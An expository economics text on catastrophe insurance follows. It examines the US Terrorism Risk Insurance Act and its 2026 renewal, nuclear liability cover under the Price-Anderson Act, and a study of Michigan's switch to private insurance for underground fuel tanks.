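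Insurers had some warning before the 2001 attacks. In 1993 a truck bomb under the World Trade Center killed six people. In Britain, Irish Republican Army bombs in the City of London had already led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism, so in 1993 insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer with a state guarantee. But American insurers had paid very little in terrorism claims, so an insurer that based its prices on its own past claims would have charged almost nothing for the risk.

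Reinsurers repaid about two-thirds of the 2001 loss and then began to exclude terrorism from their contracts. Primary insurers would have had to cover the losses from another attack alone, so they asked state regulators to let them exclude terrorism too. Most states had agreed by early 2002.

Those who could still buy cover paid far more for it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism insurance. After the attacks it could get only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. The price per $1 million of cover rose from about $167 to $46,000. Insurers would have broken even at the old price if terrorists destroyed the insured property once in 6,000 years, and at the new price if they did so once in 22 years.

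Few people can have thought O'Hare was in that much danger. Much of the increase probably reflected a shortage of capital, as after Hurricane Andrew, and the difficulty of estimating the risk. Terrorists choose their targets and adapt to defences, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act works

Developers and lenders warned that construction would stall without terrorism insurance. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created a federal backstop, a promise to pay losses above a set level. Congress meant it to last three years but has renewed it four times.

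The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial policy, on terms that don't differ materially from the rest of the policy. It doesn't set the price, and customers can refuse the cover. They can't refuse it in workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work, because state laws require that insurance to cover terrorism.

After an attack, the money moves in these steps:

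1. The Treasury secretary decides whether to certify the attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The attackers must have aimed to coerce the American public or the government, and insured losses must reach $5 million.
2. The Treasury pays nothing unless certified attacks cause at least $200 million of insured losses in a calendar year. This is the program's trigger.
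3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before on the kinds of policy the Act covers.
4. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
5. Neither the Treasury nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses beyond a cap of $100 billion a year, so policyholders would bear those themselves.
6. The Treasury recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial policies.

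Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of eligible premiums has to pay $6 billion in claims. Its deductible is $1 billion. It also pays a fifth of the remaining $5 billion, so its total cost is $2 billion and the Treasury pays $4 billion.

How much the Treasury must recover depends on a benchmark, the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years, which is $58.7 billion in 2026. If insurers' own payments fall short of the benchmark, the Treasury must recover its spending up to the size of the shortfall, plus 40%. It may also recover any spending above the shortfall.

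Every business with an eligible policy pays the surcharge, even if it declined terrorism cover, so a business in Nebraska could help pay for damage to an office tower in Manhattan.

The Federal Insurance Office asked insurers what they would pay after an imaginary attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, that also disrupted the cloud services running there. Adding up the answers from large domestic insurers, foreign insurers and captives (insurers owned by the firms they insure) gives this split:

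| Who pays | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | $5.0 billion | 34% |
| Their reinsurers, within the deductibles | $3.5 billion | 24% |
| The Treasury | $4.8 billion | 33% |
| Insurers, above their deductibles | $0.6 billion | 4% |
| Their reinsurers, above the deductibles | $0.6 billion | 4% |
| Total | $14.6 billion | |

Insurers and reinsurers would pay $9.7 billion, well below the benchmark, so the Treasury would have to recover its $4.8 billion plus 40%, or about $6.8 billion. That equals about 2% of one year's eligible premiums.

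If insurers and the Treasury each paid $50 billion after a much larger attack, insurers would fall $8.7 billion short of the benchmark. The Treasury would have to collect about $12.2 billion from commercial policyholders, but could leave taxpayers to cover the $41.3 billion it spent beyond that shortfall. The guarantee therefore resembles an expensive loan to policyholders after a moderate attack, but mostly a subsidy after a very large one.

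### How a company can insure itself with federal help

An insurer's deductible depends on its premiums, not on the size of the losses it could face. This favours captives, which often write a few very large policies for a single owner. Suppose a company's captive collects $2 million in eligible premiums and insures the company's headquarters for $500 million. The captive's deductible is only $400,000. If terrorists destroy the building, the captive pays about $100 million in all, and the Treasury pays almost $400 million.

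The captive can also buy private reinsurance for its $100 million. In 2023 captives held $41.7 billion of reinsurance against a single terrorist attack, mostly for their share of losses above the deductible. A company like BP that sees no point in buying expensive cover from smaller insurers might still find this arrangement attractive.

The Federal Insurance Office's 2025 exercise imagined an attack in Newark, New Jersey. Captives bore 27% of the insured losses but received 98% of the federal payments, because ordinary insurers mostly stayed within their deductibles. These shares depend heavily on the scenario. In the imagined Ashburn attack, captives received 46% of the federal money.

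### What companies buy and what they pay

The Treasury estimates that the share of commercial policies with terrorism cover rose from 27% in 2003 to about 60% by 2006. The latest figures depend on the measure used, and they exclude captive insurers and workers' compensation, which always includes terrorism cover.

| How the Treasury measures take-up | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | About 80% | 76% |
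| Premiums | 63% | 56% |
| Property limits | 75% | 41% |
| Liability limits | 68% | 77% |

Even the lowest of these figures is far above the 15% take-up of earthquake cover among Californian homeowners, who must also be offered the cover but can refuse it. The main difference is price. About 31% of commercial policies, measured by premium, include terrorism cover at no extra charge. When insurers do charge for it, the charge averages 2% to 3% of the total premium, a much smaller share than earthquake cover adds to a Californian homeowner's bill.

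The drop in take-up measured by property limits suggests that companies with the most property are declining terrorism cover. That would fit the theory that large firms with diversified shareholders have less reason to insure. But a committee that advises the Treasury has suggested that the drop may partly reflect companies moving their terrorism risk to other kinds of insurer, including captives. The broker Aon reports that 60% to 70% of its clients with complex property still buy terrorism cover.

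Companies that insurers consider likely targets often buy a separate policy that covers only terrorism. In 2025, separate policies that qualified for the federal backstop cost an average of $554 per $1 million of cover, compared with $27 when terrorism cover was part of a wider policy. Insurers therefore distinguish between risks to some extent, but even $554 is about one-eightieth of the rate O'Hare paid after the attacks.

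Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2015), in *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, compared how large American companies bought terrorism and property insurance, and found that demand for terrorism insurance responded less to price. One likely reason is that terrorism cover is usually a small part of a company's total premium. If it makes up 2.5% of the total, a 10% increase in its price raises the total by only 0.25%. Lenders may also insist on terrorism cover before they finance a building, which leaves the owner less choice.

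These companies all bought their insurance with the federal backstop in place, so the finding doesn't show how they would respond to unsubsidised prices. A company that ignores a 10% increase in a small charge might still drop its cover if the price rose to about 275 times its old level, as it did for O'Hare.

### Does the guarantee crowd out private capital?

Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal guarantee. A private reinsurer covering the same losses would have to charge for its capital, so it could hardly compete. Critics conclude that the Act prevents a private market from developing.

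In *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, Brown, Cummins and colleagues (2004) examined share prices around 13 events leading to the Act's passage to see whether investors thought it would help. If a lack of terrorism cover was holding back the economy, shares in companies such as builders, banks and property trusts should have risen whenever the Act became more likely, but they mostly fell. For property and casualty insurers, the Act was at best neutral, since it required them to offer terrorism cover.

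The economists suggested three possible reasons for the fall. The Act might have got in the way of better private solutions, it didn't solve the problem of nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, and it may have led investors to expect less federal aid after an attack. If investors had been counting on a more generous rescue, their reaction was a corporate version of charity hazard and doesn't show that private insurers were ready to take over.

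Event studies also depend on isolating the effect of one piece of news. A small change in the chance of a law passing is hard to detect in a bank's or railway's share price, particularly in 2002, when accounting scandals were also moving share prices. The study is good evidence against the claim that the Act rescued these industries, but weaker evidence that the Act harmed them.

Defenders of the federal program reply that there was no sizable private market for it to crowd out. The Treasury estimated that reinsurers could supply only $4 billion to $6 billion of terrorism cover in 2005, a fraction of the 2001 loss. But the program was three years old by then and may have reduced demand for reinsurance. Evidence from the months between the attacks and the Act avoids that problem, but insurers were then short of capital and may have been unusually unwilling to sell.

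Private reinsurance grew as the government took on less of the risk. In 2003, an insurer's deductible was 7% of its premiums, and the Treasury covered 90% of losses above it. Congress has since raised the deductible to 20%, cut the federal share to 80% and introduced the trigger. The Federal Insurance Office saw no disruption from the most recent changes, which Congress passed in 2015. By 2023, insurers other than captives had bought $76.6 billion of private reinsurance against a single attack.

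That figure overstates the growth because it adds up the limits of many separate contracts, and no single attack would exhaust them all. Still, private capital expanded while federal protection shrank, which suggests that the backstop was once larger than necessary.

Private insurers may still need a federal backstop. The Reinsurance Association of America, a trade group, told the Treasury that its members' participation depends on the federal program because it limits the most extreme losses. Reinsurers have an interest in keeping the program, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* also warns that the apparently robust market operates with federal support.

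Investors have shown little interest in terrorism risk elsewhere. Pool Re issued the first terrorism catastrophe bond in 2019, but bonds supply only £100 million of the £2.85 billion of protection Pool Re buys. The Treasury knows of only one other program of this kind, a French bond of €100 million.

Private insurers are particularly reluctant to cover nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, even though federal help would be available. Insurers may exclude these hazards from their terrorism cover if they also exclude them from their ordinary policies, and many do. In one model, the worst such attack would cost $625 billion, more than six times the program's cap. The Act has made cover for conventional attacks cheap and common but has left much of the largest potential loss uninsured.

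### Does it weaken precaution?

An insurer can encourage a company to install barriers or screen visitors by lowering its premium, but when terrorism cover is cheap, the discount can only be small. A company that pays $1 million a year in premiums might pay $25,000 of it for terrorism cover. Even if better security halved the risk and the insurer passed on the whole saving, the company would save $12,500 a year, less than the cost of a security guard. A company that gets the cover for free would save nothing.

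Companies would gain more from taking precautions if prices were higher, but they already have other reasons to protect their buildings. They want to keep their staff safe, and insurance can't fully compensate them for a long interruption to their business. The surcharge after an attack gives them almost no further reason, since they would pay it whether or not they had protected their buildings.

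It isn't clear that the government should want every company to take more precautions, because guarding one tower may lead terrorists to attack the building next door instead. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2005), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, argue that subsidised insurance can be useful because it discourages companies from protecting themselves at one another's expense. The argument doesn't apply to measures that reduce the damage without diverting the attack, such as shatterproof glass or good evacuation plans. Flood barriers can also harm neighbours by pushing water onto their land, but terrorists, unlike floods, can choose the least protected target.

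### France's uniform rates

France deliberately gives up most of the price signal in terrorism insurance. Its law has required property insurance to include terrorism cover since 1986. When reinsurers withdrew after the 2001 attacks, insurers and the government created a pool called GAREAT to share the largest risks. The pool buys a state guarantee through CCR, a state-owned reinsurer, so the French state, unlike the US government, receives a premium in advance.

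GAREAT's rates depend on the value of the insured property but not on its location or how attractive a target it is, so the owner of an office tower near Paris pays the same rate as the owner of a factory of equal value in a small town. The factory owner subsidises the tower owner and cannot drop the cover to avoid the cost, because it is compulsory. This prevents the adverse selection that would otherwise follow from charging the same rate for different risks.

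American insurers can vary their prices for terrorism cover more than French insurers can. In 2025, terrorism accounted for 19% of workers' compensation premiums in Washington, DC, when insurers charged for it, but only 0.3% in Vermont. These prices give American companies a stronger signal about where it is dangerous to put their staff. French companies are far more likely to have cover, but the French system would do little to encourage an owner to make a particular building safer.

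### The 2026 renewal

The current law runs until 31 December 2027, but insurers and builders want Congress to renew it well before then, since many policies and construction projects last more than a year. When Congress has put off renewal, some insurers have issued policies that would drop terrorism cover if the Act expired. Congress let the program lapse for 12 days in January 2015.

The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to pass a bill that would extend the program to the end of 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The version introduced in January did not change how insurers and the Treasury divide losses.

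The House bill would also set tighter deadlines for deciding whether to certify an attack as terrorism (Recamara 2026, *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*). The Treasury has never certified one. It never announced a decision on the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and some local businesses that had declined terrorism cover didn't know whether their insurers would treat the attack as terrorism and refuse to pay.

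The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on 28 September. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that the House and Senate bills differ on key thresholds. One chamber therefore had to accept the other's version, or both had to agree on a compromise. On 7 December, Newsroom America reported that the House planned to vote the next day on a terrorism insurance bill, which the report listed under the title of the Senate's version.

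## Liability insurance for nuclear power

Terrorism insurance mostly pays companies for damage to their own buildings and injuries to their own staff. A severe accident at a nuclear power station could also injure or displace many thousands of people who have no connection with its owner. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires insurance against this liability and limits how much the nuclear industry can owe.

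### Why utilities would not build reactors without cover

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. Electric utilities held back because a major accident, though unlikely, could bring claims far beyond any insurance they could buy. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of capacity. Reactors were also hard to insure because few policyholders would share the cost of a disaster and there was no record of accidents from which to calculate a price.

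Utilities were established companies, and an accident at one nuclear plant could have cost them everything else they owned. That gave them a reason not to go ahead, even though a bankrupt company doesn't pay for all the harm it causes (the judgment-proof problem). Their suppliers had the same worry. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that both groups indicated they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability.

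Insurers began to pool their capacity in 1956 and could then offer $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act made operators responsible for the first $60 million of claims and the federal government for the next $500 million. It capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, about $5 billion in 2019 dollars.

### The layers of cover

The Act channels claims to the plant's operator, so someone harmed by an accident doesn't have to sue every company that designed, built or supplied the plant. The operator's cover protects those companies too. This also helps insurers, because if each supplier relied on its own policy, one accident could trigger dozens of policies, and an insurer would struggle to know how much it could lose.

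For the most serious accidents, operators and their insurers also waive most legal defences, so claimants need to show only that they suffered harm, how much it cost, and that radioactive material from the plant caused it.

In 1975 Congress added a second layer of cover, which the industry pays for itself. If an accident uses up the plant's own insurance, the owner of every large reactor in the country must pay a share of the remaining claims. This payment, called a retrospective premium, falls due only after the loss. At first an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor. The second layer reached $400 million in 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence. That sum and the $160 million of insurance then available entirely replaced the government's promise for large reactors.

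Congress has since raised the retrospective premium and linked it to inflation. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it pays per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance on the site | The insurers' pool | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158.0 million for each | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge, if claims exceed the first two layers | The same owners, up to $7.9 million for each reactor | $0.75 billion |
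| Limit on liability | | About $16.3 billion |

Suppose an accident causes $4 billion of harm. The insurers pay $500 million, and the reactor owners share the other $3.5 billion, at about $37 million per reactor. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the money would arrive in two instalments. Sharing the bill gives every owner a reason to worry about badly run plants elsewhere. But the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else, so it bears only about 1% of the $3.5 billion for that reactor.

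The industry owes nothing beyond $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the law doesn't specify where the money would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the system to 31 December 2065. Reactors that join by then keep the protection for as long as they operate.

### How the insurers price a reactor

A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all the liability insurance for American nuclear plants. It is a joint underwriting association, whose members (23 insurance companies in 2019) each take a fixed share of every premium and loss. The law requires large plants to buy the most coverage that private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, so the legal minimum for those plants is the highest limit the pool offers.

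In 2025 the average premium was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A second or third reactor on the same site costs less to insure because the reactors share one $500 million limit.

Underwriters have so few nuclear accidents to learn from that they rely mainly on judgment. They consider the reactor's type, containment and operating history, but its size and location usually matter most. A large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside.

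The pool also sends nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and shares their findings and recommendations with the operators. It uses the inspections to calculate an engineering rating for each site, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Trout cites evidence that this rating correlates with the NRC's reports on the same plants and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. Because the index is usually private, the correlation suggests that the insurers' engineers can tell well-run plants from badly run ones.

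The match between the insurers' opinion and the NRC's is weaker evidence, because the insurers partly base their opinion on the NRC's. The pool considers a plant's record with regulators as part of its operating history.

The surcharge is also unlikely to change an operator's behaviour by itself. A reactor that sells 8 million megawatt-hours a year at $30 each earns $240 million. Even if a poor rating added 20% to a $1.1 million premium, the extra $220,000 would be less than 0.1% of that revenue. The pool refunds up to 75% of premiums when claims are low, but refunds depend on the whole industry's losses, which one careful operator can hardly affect.

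### What premiums implied about the chance of an accident

In 1975 an official study estimated that a reactor would suffer an accident that damaged its core about once in 20,000 years of operation. Trout reports that a 1981 study of insurers' premiums found that they implied a rate of about once in 400 years of operation. A 1992 Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of actual events supported the insurers' figure.

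The 1981 study was Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. They described the premium for one reactor for one year as

R = S × P × A ÷ [F × (1 − N)].

S is the policy's limit and P is the yearly probability of a loss that reaches it, so S × P is the expected cost of the largest accidents. Dividing by F, their share of all expected losses, adds the cost of smaller ones. N is the share of the premium that goes on expenses. A covers everything else that affects the price, including investment income, refunds and payment for bearing the risk. Solving for the probability gives

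P = R × F × (1 − N) ÷ (S × A).

The answer depends heavily on the loading, which N and A represent. The 2025 figures show how much. If a plant pays $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, the simplest reading is that insurers expect a maximum loss once in 455 years. More realistic assumptions reduce the implied probability:

| Assumption | Implied yearly chance of a maximum loss |
|---|---|
| The whole premium pays for maximum losses | 1 in 455 |
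| Expenses take 20%, and smaller accidents account for a tenth of expected losses | 1 in 630 |
| The same, and the pool must earn 4% on its capital | 1 in 1,100 |
| The same, but it must earn 8% | 1 in 3,400 |

The last two rows assume that the pool holds $500 million of capital for all 56 sites, since two maximum losses in one year are very unlikely. Under the last row's assumptions, a pool that put the chance at 1 in 20,000 would still have to charge about $930,000. A premium close to $1.1 million is therefore weak evidence of whether insurers believe the official odds, unless we know what return they require. Without adjustments for loading, the method gives an upper bound on the insurers' own estimate of the probability.

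Chernick and colleagues examined four insurance programs, covering liability, damage to the plant and the cost of lost power. They expected a maximum loss to be most likely under the lost-power program and least likely under the liability program, because an accident can ruin a reactor without doing much harm outside the plant.

That had happened in March 1979, when part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It was the only accident to close an American light-water reactor, the standard commercial type, in 517 reactor-years of operation up to early 1981. At the insurers' figure of 1 in 400 per reactor-year, about 1.3 such accidents would have been expected. At the official figure of 1 in 20,000, the chance of even one would have been under 3%. One accident is little evidence, but it was about 14 times more likely under the insurers' figure than under the official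 one.

The comparison was not quite fair to the official study, which came out four years before the Three Mile Island accident, while the premiums came from two years after it. Insurers could have been reacting to the accident. However, Arceneaux and colleagues say that liability premiums rose only modestly afterward, so hindsight probably explains only part of the difference.

The 1 in 400 figure has also been a poor forecast. At that rate, American reactors would have had about ten more comparable accidents in the roughly 4,000 reactor-years they have run since, but they have had none. Plants probably became much safer after Three Mile Island. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage at 5% over ten years, apparently for the whole fleet. That is about 1 in 19,000 reactor-years, close to the official estimate for the reactors of 1975. Insurers seem to have judged the early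 risk better than the government did, but their record is much too short to show that they can price the largest accidents, where most of the cost falls above their limit.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The Price-Anderson system worked well after Three Mile Island. Coverage was available by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Insurance adjusters advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use, and they sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

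The insurers paid about $71 million, with $42 million going to compensation and $29 million to expenses. This was about half of the $140 million of private cover then in force. No American accident has required the second layer of cover.

The March 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant was far larger. An earthquake and a tsunami led to radioactive releases from three reactors. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion, about 2,800 times what insurers paid after Three Mile Island. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, which seems to be a narrower measure. The Japanese government had to intervene financially.

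If three reactors at one American site failed in the same way, the limit on liability would be about $47.8 billion, because the owners would owe a retrospective premium for each of the three. That is about half of the lower Fukushima figure and less than a quarter of the higher one. The operators' risk studies also suggest some accidents would cost more than the limit. Their estimates of the most extreme accident's economic cost outside the plant range from $6 billion to $57 billion.

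### Is the liability limit a subsidy?

Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of the worst accidents. Estimates of the subsidy's value vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the limits that Congress had set in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and arrived at about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

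These estimates use different years' prices and limits, but they vary mostly because the chance and cost of very rare accidents are hard to estimate. If the worst accident would cost $57 billion, about $41 billion above today's limit, and the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected uncovered loss is about $410,000 per reactor per year. At 1 in 10,000, it is $4.1 million. If the accident would cost $200 billion, as Fukushima did, the expected uncovered loss is $1.8 million or $18 million at the same two probabilities. A private insurer would charge several times these amounts to pay for its capital.

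A subsidy of $600,000 would equal about 0.25% of the revenue of the reactor described earlier, too little to affect whether anyone builds one. A subsidy of $18 million would equal 7.5%, which might be enough to affect that decision.

Supporters of the Act reply that it gives victims a secure source of money and has cost taxpayers almost nothing. The low cost so far is weak evidence, since an insurer that gave away hurricane cover would also pay out little during a long calm spell. The argument about victims is stronger because, without the Act, an operator's liability would in practice end at bankruptcy. A utility worth $5 billion could not pay $16 billion, but the industry together can. The limit therefore reduces what victims receive mainly when the operator could have paid more than $16.3 billion itself.

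The American system also provides for more compensation than others do. In 2019 its private funding was $13.4 billion, more than the total for the next ten countries combined. Japan's operators had to provide only about $1.1 billion.

Raising the limit would be difficult if the money had to come from reactor owners. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the owners they examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year for each reactor. At $50 million a year per reactor, the owners of the 95 reactors would need 42 years to pay for a $200 billion accident. The second layer also shrinks by about $166 million whenever a reactor closes and leaves the system.

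For small reactors, the government still carries much of the risk. Under the rules in force in early 2025, a plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of insurance. The government would pay any claims beyond that, up to a total of $560 million, the same limit as in 1957.

### Have insurers put more of their own money at risk?

Another criticism is that private insurers have never taken on much more of the risk. Their limit for one site was $60 million in 1957, or $546 million in 2019 dollars, but the limit in 2019 was $450 million. The American Nuclear Society notes that the limit rose to $500 million in January 2024, but prices had risen by a larger percentage since 2019. The limit is therefore lower in real terms than it was when insurers knew almost nothing about reactors, despite more than 60 years of mostly profitable business.

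Defenders point out that the cover has been unusually stable. The pool raised its limit by half in 2003, when many insurers were still avoiding catastrophe risks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its members also keep more of the risk on each policy than they used to. In 1998 they kept 31% of a $200 million limit, or $62 million, and passed the rest to reinsurers. In 2019 they kept 66% of a $450 million limit, or about $297 million.

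Another 27% of the 2019 cover went to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities, so the industry was insuring that share of the "private insurance" layer itself. The mutual also provides the property insurance that the NRC requires to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this insurance for each site.

### Who deserves credit for safety?

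Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers help make nuclear plants safer. The pool has no competitors in liability insurance, so it can pay for inspections and give safety advice without a rival copying the advice or luring away customers who dislike it. The mutual requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. After one utility ignored warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

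These effects are hard to separate from the NRC's. The commission licenses and inspects every reactor and can order it to shut down. Every large American reactor has had both a strict regulator and compulsory insurance, so there are no uninsured plants to compare them with. The industry institute also gets some of its influence from the threat that the NRC will act on its warnings.

Reactor owners have a strong financial reason to avoid accidents, because they lose money when their own plants are damaged. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what the liability insurers paid. *Coping with nuclear power risks* found that the expected cost to utilities of damaged plants and lost power was large compared with the expected harm to the public, as estimated by the official 1975 study. The care owners take to protect their reactors also protects the neighbours,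 whatever the liability limit.

This reduces the damage that the limit could do to safety, but it doesn't cover every precaution. Stronger containment and better evacuation plans, for example, do little to protect a reactor whose core has already melted. They almost entirely benefit people outside the plant, and neither the owner nor the insurers would save money by reducing harm above $16.3 billion.

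## Liability insurance for underground fuel tanks

Nobody can measure how much insurers have added to nuclear safety, but their effect on safety is easier to test at gas stations. The stations' underground tanks leaked thousands of times a year in the 1990s, and Michigan changed how owners insured against leaks while neighbouring states did not.

### Why tank owners must insure

Before 1990 nearly all underground fuel tanks had a single wall of bare steel, which rusts in wet soil. Leaks grow until someone stops them, and the worst can force towns to close their wells permanently. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, put the typical cost of cleaning up a small leak in the early to mid-1990s at $60,000 to $100,000. Cleaning up a substantial leak can easily cost more than a station's future profits are worth, so the station's owner may go bankrupt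 and leave the cleanup to others.

Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1984 to regulate underground fuel tanks, and the agency issued its rules in 1988. New tanks had to resist corrosion and have leak detection. Owners of existing tanks had until December 1993 to add leak detection and until December 1998 to protect them from corrosion. Owners also had to show that they could pay for cleanups and compensate anyone a leak harmed, usually with at least $1 million of cover per leak. Most rely on private insurance or a state fund, according to EPA (2014), although large companies can insure themselves if they pass a financial test.

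Without an insurance requirement, many small tank owners would be judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay all the damages they owed. An owner with only $50,000 to lose has too little reason to pay to prevent a $125,000 leak.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, compare three remedies for this problem. Fines after a leak don't work on firms that go bankrupt. Rules about equipment and maintenance work only if regulators check compliance, and they can't check every firm. Indiana, for example, had about 17,000 active sites in 1990 and six full-time tank inspectors later in the decade. If the law requires insurance, the regulator only has to confirm that each firm has a policy, and the insurer has a reason to inspect the tanks.

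### Flat fees and risk-based premiums

Gas station owners protested that private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states created funds to pay for leaks. Most of the money came from a gasoline tax of about 1 cent a gallon. Owners typically paid $100 a year for each tank, far less than the expected cost of its leaks, so nearly all of them joined.

Private insurers charged according to risk. Yin and colleagues describe how the two systems treated owners:

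| | State funds | Private insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price per tank | The same for every tank, typically $100 | From $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank over 35 years old (one insurer, 2004) |
| Price after a leak | No change | 10% to 20% higher at the same insurer |
| Old, unprotected steel tanks | Covered | One of three insurers refused them in 1997, and the other two charged several times the price for new tanks |
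| Owners who broke the technical rules | Funds could limit their cover but often didn't | Insurers often refused tanks below the new standards, even before the rules applied to them |

An EPA official told the researchers that funds rarely punished rule-breakers because owners and legislators regarded payment as an entitlement, and because refusing to pay could leave leaked fuel in the ground.

A risk-based premium gives an owner reason to act before a tank fails. With private insurance, the owner of three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them this year instead of next, while doing the work a year early would cost about $2,700, mostly in interest. An owner in a state fund would pay the same $2,700 and save nothing on fees. Private insurance also rewarded better equipment. A double-walled tank cost $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved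 more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value.

### What happened when Michigan switched

By the mid-1990s, claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan would have needed another $234 million, and the public opposed a higher gasoline tax, so the legislature closed the fund to new claims. From July 1995, Michigan's tank owners had to turn to private insurers for cover.

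Yin and colleagues compared Michigan with Illinois and Indiana, which kept their funds. Using state records of about 236,000 tanks, they counted the leaks that owners reported or inspectors found from 1990 to 2003. Leaks were becoming less common everywhere as owners replaced old tanks to meet the federal rules, so the researchers used the decline in the other two states to estimate what would have happened in Michigan without the switch, a method called difference-in-differences. The table shows yearly leaks per 100 sites, including sites that had closed.

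| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. That is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per cleanup, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs.

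Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites in operation fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, so the switch didn't simply drive stations out of business. But the sites that closed in Michigan had leaked more than those that closed in Illinois, which accounts for about half of Michigan's extra improvement.

The other half came from sites that operated throughout the period. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan, and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. These sites' average number of tanks over 20 years old stayed at about one in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. This is what one would expect if premiums had led owners to remove their oldest tanks.

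### How strong is the evidence?

The estimate of 3,200 prevented leaks assumes that, without the switch, Michigan's unusually high leak rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's did. If it had instead fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 sites, and the switch would have prevented about 2,000 leaks.

Michigan's tanks were also older, with a median age of 14 years in 1990, compared with 11 in Illinois. Owners in every state had to upgrade or close their old tanks by the end of 1998, and Michigan had more of them, so its rate might have fallen faster anyway. But the timing of closures suggests that insurance still mattered. Many Illinois sites closed abruptly in 1999, just after the deadline, while Michigan's closures were spread over the preceding years. Some of the benefit therefore came from owners acting before the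 law required them to.

A harder problem is that Michigan was the only state in the comparison that switched. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in the records, but not for the possibility that something else changed in Michigan in 1995. Nine more states closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007, and Yin and colleagues urged other researchers to repeat the test in those states.

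Privately insured owners might also have hidden more leaks, but the savings would not have been worth the risk. Michigan inspected 30% to 40% of its tanks each year, the fine for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day, and buyers usually tested the soil before they bought a site. An owner who reported a leak faced a deductible of $5,000 or $10,000 and a premium increase of perhaps a few hundred dollars a year. Owners could also have rushed to report old leaks before the state fund closed, which would have inflated the earlier rate. But Michigan's rate was above Illinois's every year through 1995, so a rush can't explain the whole gap.

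The requirement is also meant to get leaks cleaned up, but private insurance may do this less reliably. EHS Daily Advisor's *UST Insurance* (2012) describes the EPA's concern that private policies may not fully pay for cleanups and neighbours' claims. For example, an insurer can cancel the cover of an owner who concealed an earlier leak.

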